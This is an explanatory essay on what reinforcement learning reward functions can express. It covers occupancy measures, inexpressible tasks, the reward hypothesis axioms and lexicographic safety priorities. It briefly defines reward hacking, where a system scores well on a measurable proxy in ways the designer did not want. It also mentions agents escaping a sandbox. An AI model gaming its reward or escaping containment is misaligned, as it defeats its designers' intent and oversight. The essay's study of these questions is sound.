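# What a reinforcement learning reward cannot express, and what a designer cannot put into it

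## What does a reward function tell an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as it can. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs, and the language models behind chatbots and coding agents this way. In each case, somebody has to decide beforehand what earns reward and how much. The designer has to express everything they want from the training through that one number. Working out precisely how much they can express takes a little formalism, and a toy example introduces most of it.

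### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two rooms, a storeroom and an office. The rooms are the states. At every step the robot picks one of two actions, going to the storeroom or going to the office, and if it is already in the room it picks, it stays there. It carries a parcel whenever it goes from the storeroom to the office, and the designer gives the robot 1 point for that trip and nothing for anything else. The rule that assigns the points is the reward function. This is a Markov reward because the points depend only on the current room and action, not on anything the robot did earlier. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) works through an environment with the same structure but no parcels.

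The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each room. If the robot never randomises, it has only four possible policies: always head for the storeroom, always head for the office, stay put, or shuttle back and forth.

To compare them, we need a score for a whole run, called the return. The simplest return is the sum of the rewards along the run, but this robot never stops, so that sum could grow without limit. The usual fix is to multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Practitioners mostly choose 0.9 or higher, but we use 0.5 here because halves are easy to add by hand.

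A shuttling robot that starts in the storeroom collects rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3. If it starts in the office, each reward comes one step later and counts for half as much, so the return is 2/3. The robot is equally likely to start in either room, so the policy's value, which is its expected return, is 1. "Always office" makes one delivery if it starts in the storeroom and none otherwise, so its value is 1/2. The other two policies never deliver and have a value of 0.

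The discount factor is part of what the designer tells the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has an exercise about a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because an escape after ten thousand steps scores the same as an escape after ten. Either discounting the reward or subtracting 1 point per step would make faster escapes score higher.

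### Value as a weighted sum

Most of the theory depends on a second way to compute the same values, which uses the policy's occupancy measure. For each state and action, this measure gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state, summed over steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, with later steps discounted as before. It describes how much time the policy spends in each state and what it does there, and for a given policy it does not depend on the reward function.

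| Policy | Stay in storeroom | Storeroom to office | Office to storeroom | Stay in office | Value at 1 point per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always office | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always storeroom | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four occupancy entries in each row add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − 0.5), the discounted number of steps in an endless run. (Some authors divide by this total, so that the entries read as relative frequencies; *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows that convention.) Now write the reward function as a list too, in the same order: 0, 1, 0, 0. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up, and out comes the value:

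value of policy = sum over all states s and actions a of reward(s, a) × occupancy(s, a)

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this as splitting evaluation into two steps. The first turns the policy into its occupancy measure without using the reward. The second is linear, since it sums the entries of that measure with the rewards as weights.

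So the designer of this robot chooses only four weights. The weights can make one kind of trip worth more than another, but they cannot make a trip's worth depend on which other trips the policy makes. This restriction matters when, for example, the designer wants people to know where to find the robot. The robot should then always have the same home room, and either room will do. So "always storeroom" and "always office" should both rank above "stay put" and "shuttle".

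The occupancy rows for the two home-room policies add up to 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, and so do 1.5 times the "stay put" row and 0.5 times the "shuttle" row. Under any reward function, then, the values of the two home-room policies must add up to 1.5 times the value of staying put plus 0.5 times the value of shuttling. The weights in each sum total two, so if both home-room policies had higher values than both of the others, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no reward function can rank the policies the way this designer wants.

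This case is not unusual. The four policies can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, and Skalse and colleagues found that only 12 of those rankings come from any reward function. They identify linearity in visit counts as the key to their impossibility result, and many of the other theorems about tasks that no reward can express also rely on it.

The individual weights mean less than they seem to, because different weights can produce the same ranking of policies. Suppose the designer instead gives 3 points for a delivery, 2 for the trip back, 1 for a step spent in the office and 0 for a step spent in the storeroom. The four policies now score 5, 3, 1 and 1, in the order of the table. Each score is four times the old value plus one, so the ranking is unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone connects it to preferences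 over behaviour. On their view, reward is notation, and two reward functions that stand for the same preferences have the same meaning.

### The designer's goal and the signal

The optimistic view of how much a reward function can convey is called the reward hypothesis, and it goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

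The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says a designer should use reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, it advises rewarding a chess program for winning, and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and lose the game.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward a designer gives an agent from the task the designer has in mind. In its example, Alice is the designer and Bob is an agent who maximises whatever reward he gets. Alice first decides what the task is, and then looks for a reward function (and perhaps a discount factor) that will get Bob to do it. Alice may know the environment in every detail, while Bob has to learn about it from experience.

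The reward hypothesis is barely testable unless we define the task separately from the reward function. If we define a task as a reward function, then reward functions can express every task by definition. Abel and colleagues let Alice state her task in other ways, such as a set of policies she would accept or a ranking of policies, and then ask whether any Markov reward matches it.

### Two senses of "expressing" a task

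What counts as a match? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish a weak sense and a strong one.

In the weak sense, a reward function expresses a task if the policy the designer wants is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. This is trivially possible for any fixed deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of 0 for the wanted action in each state and −1 for every other action. The wanted policy then has a value of 0, and no policy can have a higher value.

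It also gives the designer rather little. Suppose the robot's designer reasons that every delivery needs a fetching trip, and so gives 1 point for each trip from the office to the storeroom instead of for the delivery itself. Shuttling is still the best policy, with a value of 1, so in the weak sense the new reward is as good as the old one. But "always storeroom" now scores 0.5 and "always office" scores 0, the reverse of their order under the delivery reward. A robot that ends up with the second-best policy will therefore stay in the storeroom.

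Designers usually have to settle for less than the best policy. Skalse and Abate point out that in robotics, for example, finding the globally optimal policy is typically not feasible. Training might produce any of many imperfect policies, so the reward has to rank those correctly as well. A reward function therefore expresses a task in the strong sense if it ranks all policies exactly as the designer does. Most of the impossibility results concern this sense.

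Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a different example, a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is only to "reach the goal as quickly as possible", walking straight into the fire and standing still at the start count equally as failures, although the robot's owner would care which one happened.

The strong sense seems too strict, because training will never come near most policies, and a reward that ranks two very bad ones in the wrong order does no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their similarly strict definition of a safe substitute reward. Under that definition, a policy that solves climate change but scores badly at washing dishes would count against a dishwashing reward, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it. How much a failure in the strong sense matters therefore depends on which policies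 the reward ranks in the wrong order and whether training is likely to find them.

### Four ways to fall short

"The reward didn't capture what we wanted" can describe four quite different situations, and they call for different repairs.

There may be no reward function that expresses the goal, as in the home-room task. If the reward can depend only on the current room and action, neither a cleverer designer nor more computing power would help. The designer would have to change what the reward can depend on, or give up on stating the goal as a reward.

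In other cases, the mathematics guarantees that a suitable reward function exists, but nobody can write it down. A reward function for two rooms and two actions needs only four numbers, while one for a household robot needs a number for everything that might go wrong in a house. Abel and colleagues pass on the remark that it is hard to put a meaningful number on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork.

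Some rewards are easy to write, but nobody can measure them. "One point for each parcel that reaches the person who needs it, undamaged" is a good reward function on paper. But if the robot's sensors register only that it has passed through the office door, the designer will end up rewarding trips through the door. The true reward is what the designer wants, written as a reward, and a proxy reward is the measurable stand-in. Because the two differ, a system can score well on the proxy in a way the designer did not want, which is called reward hacking.

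Finally, a designer may write the right reward and measure it without error, and still not have settled what the system learns. Besides defining the task, reward supplies what Abel and colleagues call the "bread crumbs" that lead an agent towards a solution, a role they deliberately leave out of their analysis. Two rewards that rank policies identically can therefore differ in how well an agent learns from them. Some situations may also never come up in training. Suppose the two-room robot always starts in the storeroom. "Always storeroom" and "stay put" then have the same occupancy measure, because neither ever leaves the room, so every possible reward function gives them the same value. They differ only in what the robot would do in the office, so nobody can tell which one it has learned until it is placed there.

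## Which tasks can no step-by-step reward express?

The home-room example shows only that no reward can express one task in one small building, with one discount factor and one pattern of starting rooms. Abel and colleagues studied the problem more generally, in environments with finitely many states and actions and with rewards that depend only on the latest step. They proved that there are tasks no such reward can express, and they gave a procedure for identifying them.

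### Three ways to state a task

A designer can state a task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise. On the standard reading, a reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other deterministic policy is worse. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser reading, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

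A designer who wants to specify more than which policies are acceptable can give an ordering of policies. The ordering can be partial, so the designer can name a few excellent policies and some terrible ones and leave the rest unranked. On the standard reading, a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with only two ranks.

The designer can also rank trajectories, which are single runs of a fixed length. This suits instructions about how a run should go, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

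The theorem covers all three. For each way of stating a task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

Some of the counterexamples are trivial. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, as with the two-room robot that always starts in the storeroom. A designer who accepts one such policy and rejects the other has therefore set an inexpressible task. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, excludes these cases by requiring the designer to treat policies with the same occupancy measure alike, but more interesting inexpressible tasks remain.

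### Exactly one of the two

Abel and colleagues prove the theorem with two states, two actions, and the task of using each action in exactly one state. For example, suppose a robot's shifts alternate between day and night whatever it does, and in each shift it either cleans or charges. Its owner wants it to clean in one shift and charge in the other, but doesn't mind which shift is for which.

Say the robot starts with a day shift and the discount factor is 0.5. The discounted number of day shifts is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3, and the discounted number of night shifts is half that, 2/3. So the value of any policy is 4/3 times the reward for what it does by day, plus 2/3 times the reward for what it does by night. Here are two attempts at a reward function, with charging always worth 0.

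| Policy | Wanted? | Value if cleaning earns 1 by day, 2 by night | Value if cleaning costs 1 by day, 2 by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean by day, charge by night | yes | 4/3 | −4/3 |
| Charge by day, clean by night | yes | 4/3 | −4/3 |
| Clean in both | no | 8/3 | −8/3 |
| Charge in both | no | 0 | 0 |

Both attempts give the two wanted policies equal value, but in each an unwanted policy is worth more. No choice of rewards can make both wanted policies optimal without making the unwanted ones optimal too. Between them, the two wanted policies use each of the four rewards once (cleaning by day, charging by day, cleaning by night, charging by night), and so do the two unwanted policies, so the two pairs always have the same total value. If both wanted policies are optimal with value V, that total is 2V. No policy can be worth more than V, so each unwanted policy must also be worth exactly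 V.

A different discount factor would change only the weights 4/3 and 2/3. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transitions between states doesn't make the task expressible either. The same argument applies to the trajectory version of the task, because a two-shift run's total is the sum of one day reward and one night reward.

The right action by night depends on what the robot does by day, but the reward for the night shift cannot depend on that. Skalse and Abate's general rule is that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when it can be specified by listing the allowed actions in each state and letting the agent pick any combination. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the policies that follow the list optimal. Conversely, any reward function determines which actions are best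 in each state, and a policy that combines best actions from several optimal policies is itself optimal. The rule requires the agent to visit every state because, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out, an optimal policy can act badly in states it never visits.

### Always in the same direction

A more natural example of a task that no step-by-step reward can express is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the robot's position. Any of the four directions will do, so there are four acceptable policies. If the robot may start in any cell, "always north" is optimal only if north is one of the best moves in every cell. The same holds for east, south and west, so a reward that makes all four policies optimal must make every move a best move in every cell. Policies that change direction are then optimal too.

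That example depends on the robot's starting position. If the robot always started in the same cell, the four straight routes would have only that cell in common, and the designer could deduct a point for every move that leaves those routes. A different example, from the plain-language account that Abel and colleagues published with DeepMind, works even with a fixed start. A robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and must go all the way round it, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same cells in opposite directions, so both moves must be among the best in each of those cells. A robot that steps back and forth between two neighboring cells therefore scores as well as one that completes the circuit. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't determine that.

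### Randomised policies can only tie

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to vary what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The value of this mixture is the average of the three moves' rewards, which can't exceed the largest of them, so no reward can make the mixture better than every single move. The mixture ties for best only when all three rewards are equal, and then always playing rock ties for best too.

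The same holds with any number of states. The occupancy measure of a randomised policy is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, the randomised policy's value is the same weighted average of their values. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid whose corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. If a linear function on such a solid has its maximum at a single point, that point is a corner, though the maximum can also lie along a whole edge or face.

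Agents that cannot see the full state are an exception. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the best policy for such an agent, if it has no memory, may have to be random. For example, a robot may need to reach a charger that sits between two rooms it cannot tell apart. If it always goes left in these rooms, it never reaches the charger from the left-hand one, but tossing a coin at each step to choose between left and right eventually gets it there from either room.

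This matters for language models trained on verifiable rewards, which come from a mechanical check such as a test suite. These checks usually give every correct answer the same reward, so a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives them all. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions and a checker that identifies which one a model has found. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three methods on five kinds of problem, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number was as low as 22.

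They also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. None produced as many as 1.5 effectively different solutions, on problems with up to 355. There is no before-and-after comparison for these models, so their narrowness may have causes other than the reward.

Training can settle on one answer even when the reward scores several answers equally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a feedback loop that produces this in an idealised model of training. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.5, so the pushes are 0.15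 and 0.10, and the more common answer's lead grows. The effect weakens as wrong answers become rare, because the reward for a correct answer is then only slightly above the average.

Sinha and colleagues blame the objective of maximising expected return when a model concentrates on one correct answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that a reward for correctness does not itself favour this concentration, and that the training process causes it. The mathematics supports d'Aliberti and colleagues about what the reward expresses. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so spreading probability over all the correct answers has exactly the same value as repeating one. The reward therefore allows variety but does not prevent training from drifting away from it. Both groups propose changes to the training that preserve variety.

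### Finding a reward, or ruling one out

A designer with a particular task in mind needs to know whether that task is one of the impossible ones. Because values are linear in the rewards, this is a linear program, a problem of choosing numbers that make some quantity as large as possible while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve such problems efficiently. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

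1. List the "fringe", which is every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least some margin.
4. Find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If it is above zero, return those rewards. If not, report that no reward function exists.

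For the cleaning robot, the fringe consists of the two unwanted policies. Each must be worth at least one margin less than V, so their total must be at least two margins less than 2V. But we already know that their total is exactly 2V, so the margin can't be above zero, and the procedure reports that no reward expresses the task.

Checking only the fringe is enough to cover all the other unacceptable policies because of a standard fact about Markov rewards. From any policy, one can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If such a path started at an acceptable policy and left the acceptable set, it would reach a fringe policy at least as good as the acceptable policy before it, which the constraints forbid. The path therefore ends at an acceptable policy, so the optimum is acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to that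 optimum must pass through the fringe. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, and every acceptable policy is better than that fringe policy.

This saves a lot of computation, because with 20 states and 4 actions there are more than a trillion deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has only 60 neighbours. For all three kinds of task, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But that size includes the task as the designer states it, and a complete ordering of the policies in this example would have more than a trillion entries. The procedure also requires that rewards can be any number. If the designer may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that designing a reward for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

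Abel and colleagues tried the procedure on the small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes slip sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. In the squares next to it, they chose the safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward that the procedure returned, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the fast learning is to be expected, because the designer had already put a great deal of knowledge into the list of acceptable policies.

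Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that a negative answer may mean the chosen description of the state leaves out something the task depends on.

### How many tasks fail?

Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and running the procedure on every set. Their environments typically had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied these features one at a time, along with the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

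In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward function that expressed them. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the set of acceptable policies grew, and it fell most strikingly as those policies became more different from each other. The share was higher on the looser reading, where acceptable policies may have unequal values. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they used.

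A simple count suggests why size and difference matter so much. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies. For any acceptable policy, only 8 of the other 80 differ from it in a single state. If a second acceptable policy differs from it in two or more states, any reward that makes both optimal also makes the policies that combine them optimal. So at most one in ten of all possible pairs has a reward function that makes only those two policies optimal.

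Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want from a machine, though. The policies a designer finds acceptable usually have something in common, often an outcome that a reward can describe directly. The experiment shows that failures don't require elaborately constructed examples, but it can't show how often a working designer will run into one.

### One task in several environments

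Designers often don't know exactly which environment a system will run in. If they can list the candidates, and these share the same states and actions, they can pool the constraints from all of them in one linear program. Solving it either gives a single reward function that works in every listed environment or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none even when the task has a suitable reward in each environment separately.

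The proof uses two environments, each with two states, A and B, and the agent starts in one of them at random. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task in both is to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment, an agent following this policy ends up staying in A, so a reward of 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B makes the policy optimal. In the second, the agent ends up staying in B, so the rewards have to be reversed. No single choice of rewards for the two states therefore makes the policy optimal in both environments.

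This argument assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist when the reward can also depend on the action, but their own example isn't one, because Skalse and Abate's construction works in both environments. It gives a reward of 0 for the allowed actions and −1 for the others, regardless of what the actions do.

The suspicion is correct for orderings of policies, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the owner now thinks that cleaning in both shifts is best, cleaning in either one alone is second best, and never cleaning is worst. If the robot starts with a day shift, the first reward in the table expresses this ordering exactly. If it starts with a night shift, the weights of 4/3 and 2/3 swap, and under the same reward, cleaning by night is worth 8/3 and cleaning by day only 2/3. To restore the tie, cleaning by day must earn twice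 as much as cleaning by night, whereas with a day start it had to earn half as much. Both conditions hold only if cleaning earns zero in each shift, and then cleaning in both shifts is no better than never cleaning.

Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit, but some tasks don't require this. A designer who wants the agent to be in state A can reward A in both of the paper's environments and let the agent learn which actions lead there. Their example causes trouble because it requires the same actions in both environments, even though the effects of those actions change. A reward for the right action in each state does carry over between environments, but the designer must already know the right actions, and the purpose of training is usually to find them. The cleaning robot's problem is harder to avoid. Its owner wants a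 balance between two things, and the designer can't set rewards that achieve it without predicting how often, and how soon, each kind of shift will come up.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The restriction to finite environments matters less than it appears. The cleaning robot's sum still works if the two shifts are part of a larger world, even an infinite one, as long as nothing else depends on what the robot does in them. The procedure does need a finite environment, because it has to compute occupancy measures state by state. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately keep the restriction to stay close to common algorithms. Q-learning, for example, is guaranteed to converge only when the sets of states and actions are finite.

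Requiring all acceptable policies to have equal values excludes some reasonable tasks. Suppose the owner would accept any policy that cleans in at least one of the two shifts. Any reward that gives those three policies equal values also gives that value to the fourth, never cleaning, so no reward can express the task on the standard reading. The first reward in the table expresses it on the looser reading, because the three acceptable policies are worth 4/3, 4/3 and 8/3, and never cleaning is worth 0.

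A reward still cannot express "exactly one of the two." If both wanted policies were worth more than both unwanted ones, the wanted pair would have the higher total, but the two totals are equal. Miura gives the general condition for a single reward with a pass mark that acceptable policies must reach and the others must miss. Such a reward exists exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones'. The cleaning robot's task fails this condition because the midpoint between the wanted pair is also the midpoint between the unwanted pair.

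No step-by-step reward can express the task of moving in one direction on the grid, even on the looser reading. The climb that justified checking only the fringe changes one cell at a time, and a climb from "always north" has to stay among the acceptable policies. But the first change produces an unacceptable policy, one that goes north everywhere except in one cell. The same is true of the other three directions, so none of the four policies can climb. All four would have to be optimal already, and then every mixture of them would be optimal too, including the unacceptable ones.

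Whether a reward can express a task depends most on the choice of state. If the grid robot's state included the direction of its last move, the designer could express the task by rewarding the robot for repeating that move. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) describes a practical version of the problem. A designer wants an agent to do subtask B after subtask A, and D after C, but A and C leave the agent in the same state. To favor the right subtask in each case, the reward has to depend on the previous subtask as well as the current state and action. Both tasks are impossible to express only under a particular description of the state, so a designer can sometimes solve the problem by adding memory, once they notice which part of the history the task depends on.

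## Which goals do not reduce to one number?

An ordinary reward could express the tasks of the cleaning robot and the grid robot if the state included memory. Other goals cannot be expressed this way, however much the agent remembers, because they require a ranking that no single score can produce. Economists have known since the 1940s which preferences a single score can represent, and Bowling and colleagues start from that result to work out when the reward hypothesis holds.

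### From preferences to rewards

They define a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Most environments involve chance, so the preference also has to cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. The environment limits which gambles the agent can bring about, but it doesn't affect which ones the designer prefers.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down four conditions, or axioms, for such preferences:

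- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, never changes which one the designer prefers. Someone who would rather have an apple than a banana would also rather toss a coin for an apple or chocolate than for a banana or chocolate.
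- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give every history a number, called its utility, so that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

We can turn any utility function into a reward by rewarding the agent after each step with the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total, but each may depend on everything that happened earlier, so an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to identify the preferences that a Markov reward can represent.

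The fifth axiom concerns what happens when we put the same step in front of two different histories. The extra step must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some number γ, between 0 and 1. Different steps may have different values of γ, but each step must have the same γ for every pair of histories. (Coin tosses give "strength" a meaning here. A designer prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D if an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C.) The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are rewards and discount factors for which

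utility(step, then history) = reward(step) + γ(step) × utility(history)

The utility is the usual discounted sum of Markov rewards, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. The preferences determine both the rewards and the discount factors. If taking a step once has a utility of 4 and taking it twice in a row has a utility of 7, its reward is 4 and its discount factor is 3/4.

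When γ is 1 for every step, the axiom requires that, for any extra step and any two equally likely histories, the designer doesn't care which history gets the step. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a delivery robot has a good day with four deliveries or a bad day with none. Before the toss, the owner can add one early delivery to either day. Adding it to the bad day gives 1 or 4 deliveries, and adding it to the good day gives 0 or 5. Both average 2.5, so an owner who only cares about the number of deliveries is indifferent, as the axiom requires. An owner who would rather improve the bad day, so that at least one parcel always arrives, violates the axiom for γ = 1 but can still satisfy the other four.

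Abel and Ho point out that the theorem also needs a link between preferences over histories and preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferring one policy to another means preferring the histories it produces from some point onwards, even if the preference switched back and forth earlier. Abel and Ho call this assumption natural, but only one choice among several. The assumption rules out any preference between policies that always produce the same histories.

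### Goals that break an axiom

Completeness fails when a designer has no view on how two values compare. This is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two taxi rides will take whichever one becomes a dollar cheaper, but someone who can't weigh a faster ride against a safer one may still be unable to choose after the discount.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let human judges label two runs as incomparable, as well as better, worse or equal. Existing methods commonly discard such pairs, as if the judge had made a mistake. Drago and colleagues instead follow the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that it violates people's rationality to force a decision on them when they cannot choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. In Drago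 and colleagues' model, each run has several utilities, and a clear preference requires one run to be better on all of them. A single number can't reproduce this, because any two numbers are comparable. (Incomplete preferences also play a part in proposals for agents that accept being shut down.)

Few people defend cyclical preferences in an individual, but a group's preferences can be cyclical even when each member's are transitive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three answers, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

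Independence fails when the designer's attitude to risk depends on the whole gamble. Suppose a designer scores delivery plans by their average number of deliveries minus half the variance, to discourage unpredictable results. A plan that always makes 1 delivery scores 1. A plan that makes 4 or none with equal probability has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores 0, and the designer prefers the steady plan.

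If there is also a 50% chance that the day brings 4 deliveries whichever plan the designer picks, the designer's preference reverses. The steady plan then gives 1 or 4 deliveries, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25, and scores 1.375. The erratic plan gives 4 deliveries three times out of four, with an average of 3 and a variance of 3, and scores 1.5. The designer now prefers the erratic plan, although the change was the same for both. No utility function can represent this reversal, even one that takes the whole history into account.

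The fifth axiom fails when a preference between two futures depends on what came before them. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken a preference, or cancel it if γ is 0, but can't reverse it. The cleaning robot's owner has a preference that does reverse, because the day shift determines which night shift is better.

Preferences about delay can reverse as well. Bowling and colleagues mention people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, would rather take the $100 than wait another day for $110. If these people already prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, adding a 100-day wait to both options reverses their preference. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers a different set of axioms, in which every comparison is conditional on a quantity that carries information forward from earlier steps.

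### Priorities with no exchange rate

Continuity fails when one thing takes absolute priority over another. For example, a company might hold that no number of deliveries justifies any increase in the risk of killing a pedestrian. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called Safety First. The axiom describes an outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it.

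A goal may rank a good day above a dull day, and a dull day above any gamble that risks a fatal accident. Continuity requires some gamble between the good day and the accident to be exactly as good as the dull day. No gamble meets this requirement, because any chance of an accident makes a gamble worse than the dull day, and with no chance of one it is better.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that if utility theory drops the continuity axiom, the utility of a gamble becomes a list of numbers. We compare two lists in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words, by the first entry at which they differ. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under Safety First two entries are enough if continuity holds among the safe outcomes. The designer first compares the gambles' probabilities of disaster and, only if these are equal, compares their expected utilities given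 that no disaster happens.

The result also holds for sequences of steps if past events don't change preferences about the future. In one example, an agent has four steps left and faces a 10% chance of disaster whenever it leaves certain states. It gives up a large reward from one state because the route to it is riskier, but goes for the reward from another state, where both directions are equally risky.

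Designers often try to get the same effect with a large penalty. If a delivery earns 1 point and a fatal accident subtracts a million, the robot will still take an extra one-in-two-million risk of an accident to make one more delivery. A larger penalty reduces the risk the robot will take for a delivery, but not to zero.

How much this matters depends on whether the reward must only make the right policy optimal (the weak sense) or rank all policies correctly (the strong sense). If we ignore discounting, a known environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. A large enough penalty then makes the right policy optimal. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But randomised policies can differ in risk by arbitrarily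 small amounts, so no finite penalty ranks all policies correctly.

Strict priority is also very demanding. Nearly everything a delivery robot does slightly changes the chance of an accident, and if actions rarely tie exactly on that risk, the second goal in the list hardly ever affects the choice. The safest option is probably to stay parked. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the designer cannot trade one goal for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Strict priority is easier to accept for keeping a system inside a sandbox, an application they suggest, because an agent can often do useful work without any risk of escape.

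### Several objectives, one reward

Most designers with several objectives accept some trade-offs. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward can capture those trade-offs. They start with a separate reward for each objective, all with the same discount factor, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on those rewards. They prove that, for any such rule, if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

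The reason is again linearity. Two policies with the same expected return on every objective must tie in the overall ranking, so the value under the single reward can change only when the expected return on at least one objective changes. That value and the expected returns are all linear in the occupancy measure, so the value must be a weighted sum of the returns, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

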